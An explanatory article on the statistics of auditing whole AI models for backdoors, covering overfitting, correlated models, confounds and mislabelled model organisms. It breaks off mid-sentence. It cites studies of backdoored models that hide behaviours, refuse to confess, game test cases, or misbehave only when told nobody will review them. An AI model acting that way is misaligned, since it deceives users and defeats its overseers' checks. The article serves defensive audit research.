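# Overfitting when whole AI models are classified from their internal features

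## Trained models as data points

An audit classifier is a statistical classifier that assigns a trained AI model to a class, most often "backdoored" or "clean", based on measurements of the model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The model works as expected on every other input (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*), so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably miss the backdoor. Some researchers instead examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input), hoping that the backdoor has left a trace there that a classifier can learn to recognise.

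For an audit classifier, each trained model is a single example. An auditor often has at most a few hundred models, sometimes fewer than fifty, but can measure thousands or millions of numbers in each. A classifier can therefore fit the models it was trained on perfectly and still do no better than guessing on a new one, which is called overfitting.

### One row per model

A recent case shows what the task looks like in practice. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that fine-tunes a large model without changing the original weights. People share adapters on public websites, and a user who downloads one cannot easily tell whether its maker hid a backdoor in it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried to screen adapters without running them. They looked at one layer of the model and at the four weight matrices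 there that carry out attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another. For each matrix they took the change that the adapter makes and computed five numbers:

- its largest singular value, which measures how strongly the change acts in its strongest direction
- its overall size (the Frobenius norm)
- the share of the change that lies in the strongest direction
- how evenly the change spreads over all its directions (the entropy)
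- how far a few extreme entries dominate the matrix (the kurtosis).

Each adapter yields 20 measurements, five from each of four matrices. These form one row of a table, with a last column for the label. For each of three base models, the team built such a table by training 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Adapters that score above a threshold count as backdoored. The team fitted the coefficients on four fifths of the rows and chose the threshold on the remaining fifth. On 100 further adapters, half of them backdoored, the classifier made no mistakes for any of the three base models.

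Statisticians write n for the number of examples and p for the number of features, a feature being one number measured on each example. Here n is 500 and p is 20. Each row can be treated as a point in a space with p dimensions. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) treated each network as a point, with every weight as a coordinate. They called this space the neural weight space, and a classifier that works on it a meta-classifier.

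A probe, the more familiar tool for looking inside a model, reads one model's activations while that model processes a text, and labels the text, for example as true or false. Its examples are texts, and a researcher who wants ten times as many can usually download them. Each example for an audit classifier is a trained model, so getting ten times as many takes ten times as many training runs. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, took 546 labelled training prompts from a public collection but had to train every adapter separately, and the two main groups of adapters numbered 34 and 23.

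### Few models, many measurements

Models are scarce partly because training them takes a lot of computation, and partly because each one needs a correct label. Researchers can't tell just by inspecting someone else's model whether it contains a backdoor, so they mostly train the examples themselves, with and without the flaw. A model deliberately trained to have a known flaw is called a model organism.

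Datasets of trained models have stayed small. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), in which a language model reviews a one-page summary of a weight change, includes a test on 48 backdoored and 48 clean adapters. Larger collections came from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran a series of detection rounds, each with its own set of labelled models, and is documented in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used seven of these rounds, which supplied between 120 and 288 training models each. A single model often had tens or hundreds of millions of weights. For 200 models of 50 million weights each, a table with one row per model and one column per weight has 250,000 times as many columns as rows.

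Each classifier has even fewer models to train on than these figures suggest, because models can share a dataset only if their features correspond. The thousandth weight in one architecture does not correspond to the thousandth weight in another. In the ninth TrojAI round, the 210 training models covered three language tasks with three architectures each, so Huster and colleagues had to train nine separate classifiers on about 23 models each.

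The large collections of trained models contain very small networks. In *MLDS*, Clemens (2021) trained over 750,000 networks on the idle home computers of more than 2,200 volunteers. Many of these networks had just 4,364 weights and imitated simple machines with eight input signals and eight outputs. Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 image classifiers with roughly 20,000 to 390,000 weights each, though only 3,000 of them shared one fixed architecture. Training thousands of networks is practical at this size, but nobody does it with large language models, which is one reason so much of the recent work uses adapters.

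### Patients and genes

Medical researchers began working with the same kind of table in the 1990s, when microarrays came into use. These chips measure the activity of thousands of genes in one test. In 1999, Golub and colleagues used them to distinguish acute lymphoblastic from acute myeloid leukaemia. *Not Only Mutations Matter*, a review of the field, counts theirs among the first two studies to show that gene activity across the genome could classify cancers. They trained on 38 patients and tested on 34. The chip carried 7,129 probes for 6,817 genes, according to *Gene Features Selection for Three-Class Disease Classification*, so the training table had about 180 genes for every patient.

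A patient corresponds closely to a trained model, a gene to a weight or an activation, and the diagnosis to the label. Patients with a confirmed diagnosis were scarce for much the same reason that models with a known label are scarce now.

*A Population Proportion approach for ranking differentially expressed genes* reports that Golub's team picked 50 genes and used them to classify 29 of the 34 test patients correctly, declining to judge the other five. The signal was evidently real, but which genes carried it was much less certain than the list of 50 suggested. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* notes that Guyon and colleagues derived a signature of only eight genes from the same data, and the *Population Proportion* study classified 33 of the 34 test patients correctly with six. Part of the explanation may be biological, since two different diseases can differ in hundreds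 of genes at once. Another part is that the table has thousands of columns and only a few dozen rows, so many different small sets of columns will match the labels about equally well. An auditor who finds a dozen weights that separate backdoored models from clean ones should expect that other sets of a dozen would have separated them too.

A laboratory with enough computing time can train more models of either class, which gives the auditor one advantage over a physician, who has to wait for patients.

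### Error rates, AUC and cross-validation

Suppose an auditor fits a classifier to 40 models to detect which ones are backdoored, and it labels all 40 correctly. Its training error, the share of mistakes on the models used to fit it, is zero. On 20 new models it gets six wrong, so its test error is 30%. This gap is the usual symptom of overfitting. The classifier has learned coincidental patterns in the 40 models as well as whatever distinguishes backdoored models in general. Okser, Pahikkala and Aittokallio (2013), in *Genetic variants and their interactions in disease risk prediction*, observe that genome-wide data has so many features that it is not very hard to find some that fit a small training set almost perfectly but fail on unseen data. They conclude that researchers should always test on data not used in training.

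Accuracy can mislead when the classes differ in size. In the 20-feature study, 400 of the 500 adapters were clean, so a classifier that labeled every adapter clean would have been 80% accurate. Researchers therefore usually report two other measures as well.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

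The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the classifier flags, and unlike the AUC it depends on a threshold. With the threshold at 0.45, the classifier flags one of the two clean models, a false positive rate of 50%, and catches two of the three backdoored ones. At 0.6 it flags neither clean model and still catches the same two backdoored ones. A low false positive rate means little without the share of backdoored models caught, because a classifier that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* the reviewer flagged none of the 48 clean adapters and none of the 48 backdoored ones when it used the weight summary. When it used a page comparing the models' outputs, it flagged one clean adapter, a rate of about 2%, and 41 backdoored ones.

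When models are scarce, setting some aside for testing leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation is the common solution. An auditor with six models, A to F, trains a classifier on C, D, E and F and tests it on A and B. The auditor then trains a new classifier on A, B, E and F and tests it on C and D, and trains a third on A to D and tests it on E and F. Each model is tested once, with a classifier that was not trained on it. If one of the six is misclassified, the estimated error is 1/6, or about 17%.

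### Cover's counting theorem

For classifiers that draw a flat boundary, such as logistic regression, we can calculate how little a training error of zero can mean. The boundary, called a hyperplane, is a point on a line when the table has one feature and a straight line in a plane when it has two. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) asked how many of the possible ways of labelling a set of points a hyperplane can separate without a mistake. Cover traced the core of the proof, which was already old, to the geometer Schläfli.

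There are 2ⁿ ways to assign two labels to n models. S(n, p) is the number of these labelings that a hyperplane can separate when each model is a point in a space of p features. The count requires the points to be in general position, which here means that no p + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane. In a plane, for example, no three may lie on one line.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation, for hyperplanes that pass through the origin; the same argument works for hyperplanes in any position. Start with n models and add one more. Take any labelling of the old models that a hyperplane can separate. If one of the hyperplanes that separate it passes exactly through the new point, a slight shift in either direction puts the new model in either class, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If none does, the new model can only go on one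 side, and the old labelling gives rise to one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are S(n, p − 1) labellings that count double. Hence

S(n + 1, p) = S(n, p) + S(n, p − 1).

A single model can have either label, so S(1, p) = 2, and working upwards from there gives

S(n, p) = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, p)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

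Three models with one feature are the smallest case in which some labellings fail. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. In the other two, the middle model differs from both its neighbours, so no single cut on a line can isolate it. With four models, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of 16, or half.

Both of the theorem's thresholds follow from the formula. If n is at most p + 1, the bracket contains every term of its row of Pascal's triangle and adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so S(n, p) equals 2ⁿ and a hyperplane can separate every possible labelling. If n is 2(p + 1), the bracket contains the first half of the row, which is symmetrical, so a hyperplane can separate half of all labellings. With 20 features, the thresholds are 21 and 42 models.

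Cover also asked what a perfect fit implies for the next example. Call a new model ambiguous if one error-free hyperplane would place it among the backdoored models and another among the clean ones. Averaged over all separable labellings, the chance of this is S(n, p − 1) divided by S(n, p). For 20 features the two formulas give these values:

| Models (n) | Labellings that a hyperplane can separate | Chance that a new model is ambiguous |
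|---|---|---|
| 15 | all | 100% |
| 21 | all | almost 100% |
| 30 | 98.8% | 98% |
| 42 | 50% | 76% |
| 60 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 100 | about 1 in a billion | 25% |
| 500 | fewer than 1 in 10¹¹⁴ | 4% |

An auditor who separates 15 models perfectly with 20 features therefore learns nothing from the perfect fit, because random labels would have separated just as well. The fit alone does not determine the class of a sixteenth model. The classifier might still be good, since Cover deliberately did not account for any clustering of the two classes, or for the fact that many training methods place the boundary midway between them. If backdoored and clean models form two tight clusters, a boundary through the gap will work well even with 15 examples, but the auditor has to test it on new models to find out.

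The flexibility of a hyperplane cannot explain perfect separation of 500 adapters with 20 features. The two groups differ in those 20 numbers, whether because of the backdoor or because of something else in how their makers produced them. This assumes that nobody used the labels to choose the features. Choosing the best 20 out of a million would give the hyperplane far more flexibility than 20 dimensions normally allow.

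The assumption of general position may not hold here, because measurements of trained models tend to vary together. If three of the 20 columns are exact linear combinations of the others, the points lie in a 17-dimensional space and the landmarks drop to 18 and 36. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) makes this adjustment to Cover's theorem for points confined to a subspace. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue that general position usually fails for data with such hidden structure, and prove that a hyperplane can then separate fewer labellings. So 15 real models might be a little harder to separate than the table implies. The conclusion about 500 still holds, because the formula is an upper limit for any set of points, which *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states as a lemma.

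Measuring more features can cancel the benefit of collecting more models. When the number of models n and the number of features p are both large, a linear classifier can almost never separate random labels perfectly if p is below half of n, and almost always can if p is above it. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) applies this result of Cover's to logistic regression. An auditor with 500 models who measured 300 features instead of 20 could expect to separate coin-flip labels perfectly.

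When raw weights are the features, the number of features (p) exceeds the number of models (n) by so much that a perfect fit to the training set is practically guaranteed. Such a fit can fail to carry over to new models, as the small networks collected by Clemens show. For each of the five simple machines, Clemens trained classifiers on 800 clean networks and 800 with a backdoor, using all 4,364 weights. Because each training set has fewer networks than weights, some hyperplane separates its two classes perfectly, barring exact coincidences among the weights. Accuracy on 400 further networks varied widely between machines. The best of six classifiers labelled every network correctly for one machine, while all six scored between 48% and 55% for another, which is close to chance.

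## Assembling the models: shared ancestry, batches and labels

Estimates of how well a classifier will do on new models assume that the n examples are independent. Trained models rarely are, and later steps of an analysis can do little to fix a badly assembled collection.

### Counting independent models

Two fine-tunes of the same base model start from the same weights and usually stay close to them. Training on the same dataset then moves both in a similar direction, and using the same random seed can give them the same initial adapter weights and the same order of training examples. The auditor therefore learns less from measuring the second model than from measuring the first.

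Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would fix an average equally precisely. For n models in groups of m, where r is the correlation between two models from the same group, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose one feature has variance s² across models. The variance of its sum over a group of m models is the total of m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of rs², so the group's average has variance s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. Averaging over n/m independent groups gives a variance of s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. An average over k independent models has variance s²/k, and setting the two equal gives k = n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

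With 30 models in three groups of ten and r = 0.8, the effective sample size is 30/8.2, or about 3.7. Other arrangements with the same correlation give these values:

| Models | Groups | Models per group | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 3 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 30 | 15 | 2 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 30 |

Adding another 270 fine-tunes from the same three groups helps almost not at all, while spreading the original 30 over more groups helps a great deal. Here, r is the share of a feature's total variance that lies between groups. It differs from feature to feature, and an auditor with only three groups can estimate it only roughly. For a test score, the relevant correlation is between the classifier's mistakes, meaning how likely it is to get the other members of a family wrong if it gets one wrong.

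Real collections of models have several overlapping kinds of group. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models for testing audit methods, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each plays a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The team instilled each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 chats that demonstrate it mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates answers that give nothing away, or KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal the behaviour. The collection has one model for each combination of behaviour, instilling method and concealment method.

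Four models share each behaviour. If r within a behaviour were 0.8, the 56 models would provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. The true figure could be lower, because models made by the same recipe may also resemble each other across behaviours. Some pairs probably share half their training. The team froze the adapter that carries the behaviour, trained a second adapter against confession and added the two together, so the SFT and KTO versions of a model seem to contain the same first adapter. All 56 models also share one base model, so they count as a single example when testing whether a method works on other base models. The team also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B, which add a second base model but reuse the same training data.

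### Splitting by group

Related models cause more trouble when some land in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose 20 people each upload ten adapters, and ten of those people put a backdoor in every adapter while the other ten never do. Assume that a backdoor leaves no trace in the weights, but that each person's adapters are nearly identical to one another. If an auditor splits the 200 adapters at random into five parts for cross-validation, each test adapter will have about seven others from the same person in the training set. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training adapter will then score close to 100%, although there is nothing to detect. If the auditor instead holds out all of a person's adapters together, the same classifier will score about 50%, which is chance level, as it should be.

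Medical researchers face the same problem when one patient contributes several scans or recordings. A random split by record puts the same patient in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can succeed by recognising the patient. Splitting by patient prevents this, as splitting by family does for models.

Which groups to hold out depends on the claim. To claim that a classifier would recognise new behaviours, an auditor using AuditBench would hold out one behaviour at a time, training on 52 models and testing on four. To claim that it would work on new training methods, the auditor would hold out one of the four recipes at a time, training on 42 models and testing on 14. To claim both, the auditor would have to remove from the training set every model that shares the test model's behaviour or recipe, which leaves 39.

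In AuditBench, success at identifying a model's hidden behaviour varied with its training recipe. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model investigate each of the 56 models with various tools and name its hidden behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and been trained with SFT not to confess, but in only 22.2% on those that had learned from chats and been trained with KTO. Tools that read the model's internals raised success on the document-and-SFT models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it on KTO models by three to four percentage points. The investigator examined one model at a time, so these results do not directly measure an audit classifier, but they show that evidence from internals can help under one recipe and mislead under another.

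### A blood test for ovarian cancer

Even a collection of fully independent models can give misleading results if the two classes differ in something besides the flaw. Such a difference is called a confound, and cancer research has a well-documented example.

Doctors find most ovarian cancers late, when about 35% of patients survive five years, compared with more than 90% of those diagnosed at stage I. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern of proteins in the blood could reveal the disease even at stage I. They put serum on a coated chip, knocked proteins loose with a laser and timed their flight down a tube, which gives each protein's mass relative to its charge. Each sample produced a spectrum of about 15,200 values.

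The training set had 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without it. A search program started with hundreds of random sets of five to 20 values from the spectrum, then repeatedly kept the sets that best separated the two groups and recombined them. It ended with five values that separated all 100 women correctly. The team then applied this pattern to 116 further samples whose diagnoses the operators did not know. It detected all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I, a sensitivity of 100%. It also correctly classified 63 of the 66 women without cancer, a specificity of 95%.

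The design looked careful, because the test samples played no part in choosing the pattern and the paper states that the laboratory ran cancer and control samples intermingled on the same chips. The team also published its spectra and then two more datasets, one from rerunning the same 216 samples on a different type of chip and one from 253 new samples that a robot had prepared.

Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, examined all three data sets. In the original data, the spectra of 16 women with benign diseases looked quite unlike the other 200 but resembled the spectra from the rerun. This suggests that the laboratory changed its procedure partway through the first experiment, perhaps by switching chips. The search program had put all 16 in a separate category, neither cancer nor healthy, an apparent success that a change of procedure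 would also have produced.

Baggerly and colleagues found a bigger problem in the 253 new samples. Two values were enough to separate all the cancer samples from all the healthy ones with a straight line, and one of those values lay at a mass-to-charge ratio of 2.79, in a region of instrument noise where no protein could appear. They concluded that the laboratory must have handled the two groups differently. The published patterns also did not work across experiments. The five values chosen on the rerun did not separate the 253 new samples, although both experiments used the same type of chip. The best single value published for the new samples classified 238 of them correctly but did not separate the groups in the rerun.

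Differences in sample handling alone could produce near-perfect figures. Suppose a laboratory measures its cancer samples one week and its healthy samples the next, and the instrument drifts slightly in between. The drift shifts thousands of the 15,200 values. A search for a few values that separate the groups will pick up the drift, and those values will also separate the groups in a concealed test set drawn from the same two weeks. Sensitivity and specificity can both be near 100% even though the classifier has learned only to tell the two weeks apart.

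It is less certain that this explains the original *Lancet* result. The separation by noise occurred in the later dataset, and in the first one the cancer and healthy spectra resembled each other much more than either resembled the benign cases. Baggerly and colleagues could not rerun the first analysis because the published spectra had gone through an irreversible correction. They wrote that they would probably have supported publication themselves based on the first dataset.

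The original team objected that the noise region lies outside the instrument's calibrated range, and that random mixing of the samples on the chips had ruled out such a bias. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, replied that the team's website now described the 253 samples as "not randomized", and that 18 values chosen at random separated these samples almost perfectly. In a later dataset from a more precise instrument, they found that the laboratory had run all the controls before any of the cancer samples, and that a machine breakdown had mainly affected the later runs. The original team answered that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise that experiment. This makes no difference to the reported accuracy, since a planned run order separates the classes as well as an accidental one.

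Better statistics on the same data do not remove the effect of run order. Ceccarelli, d'Acierno and Facchiano (2009), in *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, worked on what appears to be the same high-precision dataset. They chose features only within each training part of the cross-validation, repeated the procedure 1,000 times and reached 98.2% accuracy and an AUC of 0.996. Their method protects against features that fit by chance, but not against run order, which is a real difference between the groups and is present in every test part too.

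Studies with tighter designs found a weaker signal. *A critical assessment of SELDI-TOF-MS for biomarker discovery in serum and tissue* used strict sampling protocols and a separate group of patients for validation. Its classifiers distinguished cancers from benign tumours with 73% to 81% accuracy. This is harder than distinguishing cancer patients from healthy women, so confounds may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

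*Lessons from controversy* (2005) recounts that plans to sell a screening test by early 2004 were delayed amid doubts about its reliability. Correlogic Systems, the company behind the search program, withdrew its planned US launch after the Food and Drug Administration insisted on premarket approval, according to The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck*. Levine, speaking for the company, told MDedge that the 2002 work was "just a proof-of-concept study" and that the critics were going over outdated data.

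### Confounds in trained models

A presentation in the National Academies' *Assessing the Evidence Base for Cancer Screening as New Technologies are Developed* (2020) defines bias as a systematic difference between the groups other than "cancer vs not". It recommends treating an observational study as guilty until proven innocent. An auditor could take the same attitude to a collection of models. The likely confounds are known in advance:

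| Difference | How it arises | What a classifier can pick up | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Flawed models get extra examples, or text from another source | Topic and style of the extra text | Use the same prompts for both classes and change only the answers that carry the flaw |
| Training steps | More data means more updates | A larger weight change | Fix the number of updates |
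| Learning rate | The maker adjusts it until the flaw takes hold | Size and spread of the weight change | Draw it from the same list for both classes |
| Software version | The maker trains one class months after the other | New default settings, rounding or file formats | Train both classes in mixed order on the same machines |
| Clean accuracy (performance on ordinary inputs) | Training in the flaw damages other abilities | General damage | Compare both classes on ordinary tasks and retrain where they differ |

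Sheshadri and colleagues nearly released AuditBench with a confound of this kind. While checking their first set of models, they scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations and found 2,240 in which the model had continued past the end of its own answer and made up the user's next message. KTO models produced 2,235 of these. The fault arose because about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly gave the model a user's message to imitate instead of an assistant's. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all its experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

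The bug did not correlate with any one hidden behaviour, so it would not have helped a classifier tell the behaviours apart. But if an auditor had used the KTO models as the flawed class and trained clean models by another method, a classifier could have separated the two perfectly by detecting the habit of writing the user's lines. The score would have given the auditor no reason to suspect this.

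General damage is harder to remove, because it can be a real effect of training in the flaw. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 published models, each with a hidden decision rule, such as when to recommend buying a car, and retrained each to follow the same rule by a different method. The published models had learned by imitating target answers, while the retrained ones learned from pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The published models reached 86% of the base model's score on a chat benchmark, and 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the base model's. Retraining significantly improved both. In another collection, two models each showed their planted behaviour in about 71% of cases, but one chatted normally and the other kept repeating itself.

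A classifier trained on the damaged versions might learn to detect damage. It would then miss a backdoor that someone had inserted more carefully, and could flag a clean model that had been fine-tuned badly. All 11 earlier projects that Wang and colleagues surveyed reported how often their models showed the target behaviour, but none fully measured general chat quality. Wang and colleagues propose moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the base model, which restores ordinary abilities but somewhat weakens the target behaviour.

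Baggerly and colleagues used the noise region as a negative test. A classifier should fail there, and if it succeeds, something other than biology separates the groups. Auditors can build a similar test by fitting a classifier only to the training log, including the number of steps, the learning rate, the date, the software version and the accuracy on ordinary inputs. If this classifier predicts the label well, the weights may contain the same information, and a high score from a classifier fitted to the weights is weak evidence that it detects the flaw. If the log classifier fails, the logged items are less of a concern, but differences that were not logged could still separate the groups.

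### Matched pairs and randomisation

The most direct way to remove known confounds is to train a clean twin for every flawed model, with the same base, settings and data apart from the examples that produce the flaw. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five such pairs from Qwen3-8B. Each flawed model misbehaves only when its instructions indicate that nobody will review its answers. In that case, one model leaves out dangers that are obvious from the user's question, for example, and another stops partway through a list of tasks. Each twin was trained on the same user messages and instructions as its flawed counterpart, but always with a proper answer. All ten models had the same adapter size, learning rate, number of passes through the data and random seed.

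One remaining difference was the amount of training. Each flawed model had about 7,200 training examples and each twin about 3,600, because the team had added examples that taught the flawed models to behave well in other situations. With five passes through the data in batches of 16, each flawed model received about 2,250 updates and each twin about 1,120. Kane and colleagues used the pairs to study how quickly a model picks up a behaviour in further training. If an auditor reused them to train a classifier on weights, the classifier might separate all ten by the size of the weight change alone. Replacing examples instead of adding them would have kept the totals equal.

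Pairing also makes the correlation between related models useful, because comparing the two models in a pair cancels whatever they share. If their correlation is r, the variance of the average difference between the classes is multiplied by 1 − r. At r = 0.8 it falls to a fifth, which would otherwise take five times as many unrelated models. In the earlier example, which concerned an overall average, the same correlation reduced the effective number of models from 30 to 3.7. Twenty pairs from one base model can therefore show very precisely what a backdoor does to that base, but not whether it does the same to another.

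Twins have to stay on the same side of any train-test split. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar model will always be wrong, because the most similar model is the twin and twins have different labels.

Randomisation balances, on average, the differences that nobody thought to match. The auditor first draws the settings for each model and then randomly chooses which models receive the flaw, so that no setting can influence the label. The order of the training runs should also be random, and whoever extracts the features should not know which models are flawed. Baggerly and colleagues gave cancer laboratories the same advice, and wanted everyone from the nurse to the technician to work without knowing the diagnosis. They also recommended processing some of the same samples under both the old and new procedures after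 any change. For models, this means retraining a few from each class whenever the software changes.

In a small collection, random assignment can still leave the classes unbalanced. Suppose an auditor trains 12 models, six under each of two software versions, and picks six of the 12 at random to receive a backdoor. In 57% of possible draws, one version ends up with at least four of the six backdoored models. Picking three at random from each version avoids this. With few models, it is better to balance known differences and randomise the rest.

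### Checking that flawed models show the flaw

The label on a model organism records what its maker tried to do, and the attempt may have failed. Kane and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to use AuditBench. They took the Qwen 3 14B versions of 13 of its 14 behaviours, all trained on chats and then trained with KTO not to confess, and tested whether each model behaved as described. They had publicly registered two conditions before the test. On prompts that should trigger the behaviour, the model had to show it more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than plain Qwen 3 14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

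Seven of the 13 models passed. These oppose AI regulation, withhold help that might harm animals, give Anthropic researchers only praise, invent citations, encourage emotional attachment, defend the dignity of objects, and write code that just memorises the test cases. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to their mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russia, build loopholes into reward functions, and slip messages about AI welfare into synthetic data.

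Failing this test does not prove that a behaviour is absent. AuditBench describes the leaning towards Russia and the self-promotion as subtle, and a subtle bias may appear in fewer than half of all answers. A model may also flatter users often and still fail because the untrained model does so nearly as much. Sheshadri and colleagues used a less strict test on the Llama versions, and all 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama. The two results are consistent because training changed the models, but changed some of the smaller versions too little for a clear-cut label.

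Checking a model's label requires knowing what triggers its hidden behaviour, which the maker of a model organism does know. Without using the trigger, Kane and colleagues could not tell their own five flawed models from their clean twins. They tried ten known techniques for getting a model to reveal a hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers per technique from each model, and the flawed and clean models showed signs of one equally often.

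The check should also include prompts without the trigger. A model that misbehaves on every prompt has an obvious flaw instead of a hidden one, so Wang and colleagues measure how often the behaviour occurs on a second set of prompts with the trigger removed. For the model that praises only Anthropic researchers, Kane and colleagues wrote prompts that were identical except that the user worked at OpenAI. The clean models also need both sets of prompts, because base models have quirks that fine-tuning may strengthen.

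### What wrong labels do to a score

Wrong labels usually make a good classifier look worse. Take a classifier that detects the actual behaviour without error, and test it on the 13 screened models and a set of clean ones. If the six that failed are in effect clean, it flags seven of the 13, and the auditor records a detection rate of 54%. The AUC falls as well. Let a be the share of supposedly flawed models that are really clean, and b the share of supposedly clean models that are really flawed. If mislabelled models score like the class they belong to, then

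measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b).

With a = 6/13, b = 0 and a true AUC of 1.0, the measured AUC is 0.77. Mislabelled models in the training set also make the classifier worse, because it learns to assign clean-looking weights to the flawed class.

Wrong labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. The six models that failed the check went through the same kind of training as the seven that passed, and that training may have left traces in their weights. A classifier that detects those traces will flag all 13 models and be credited with finding 13 hidden behaviours, when only seven are clearly there. This mistake is easy to make with AuditBench, because all 56 of its main models have a planted behaviour. If an auditor compares them with the untouched base model, there is only one clean example, and any sign of fine-tuning will separate it from the rest. The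 clean class has to consist of models fine-tuned by the same recipe on harmless data.

Dropping the models that fail a label check makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the task easier, because the remaining models show their behaviour most strongly. Kane and colleagues found that their method worked on all seven of the models they kept, but this doesn't show how well it would work on subtler ones. They did set the conditions for keeping a model in advance, whereas an auditor who chooses the cut-off after seeing the classifier's scores can remove exactly the models it misclassified. If the models come in matched pairs, dropping one without its clean twin leaves the classes unmatched. The auditor can report the score both with and without the doubtful models.

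## Choosing features and a classifier

Once the models are trained and their labels checked, an auditor has to decide what to measure on each model and what kind of classifier to fit. Both choices affect how easily the classifier overfits.

### What to measure

Raw weights leave nothing out, but there are millions of them, and most are probably unrelated to the flaw. A classifier trained on them is also limited to one architecture.

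Summary statistics reduce each layer to a few numbers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) lists the ones that teams in the TrojAI programme used, including minimum, maximum, mean, norms and singular values. One team fed such statistics to standard classifiers and reached an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, but only 0.75 and 0.72 in the other two. It also found that detection became harder as models grew. Larger models have more layers, so even this approach produces more features and needs more training examples.

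It is hard to guess which statistic will work. Huster and colleagues found that the average weight norm did no better than guessing on image classifiers from the eleventh TrojAI round, although a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger and so might be expected to have larger norms. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, still classified 64% of held-out models correctly when it had each layer's norm separately.

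Results on adapters vary just as much. Lelle separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly using the size of the weight change. In the collection that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built, size was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 depending on the base model. Kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama but 0.79 on Gemma. Size is also easily confounded with the amount of training.

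Another option is to run every model on the same inputs and record its activations or outputs. Ten inputs to a model with ten output classes give only 100 output features, and outputs can be compared even between models with different architectures. But inputs chosen without knowing the trigger may not reveal a backdoor.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set. These directions, called latents, often correspond to recognizable concepts. An auditor could average each latent's activation over a fixed set of texts and use the averages as features. If the classifier relied on a latent for cooking, say, the auditor would suspect a confound in the training data. But an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so the number of features stays large. All the models also have to share one SAE,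 so in practice they must be fine-tunes of one base model. An SAE trained on that base model may have no latent for what fine-tuning added.

There is little evidence so far on whether latents can separate whole models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports fitting two kinds of classifier to SAE features from each backdoored model, and both did about as well as the best single latents. But these classifiers seem to sort inputs within one model, as a probe does.

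### Reordered units

Raw weights have a further problem. Suppose a hidden layer has two units. One multiplies the input x by 2, applies a function f and passes the result on with weight 3. The other multiplies x by −1, applies f and passes the result on with weight 5. The output is

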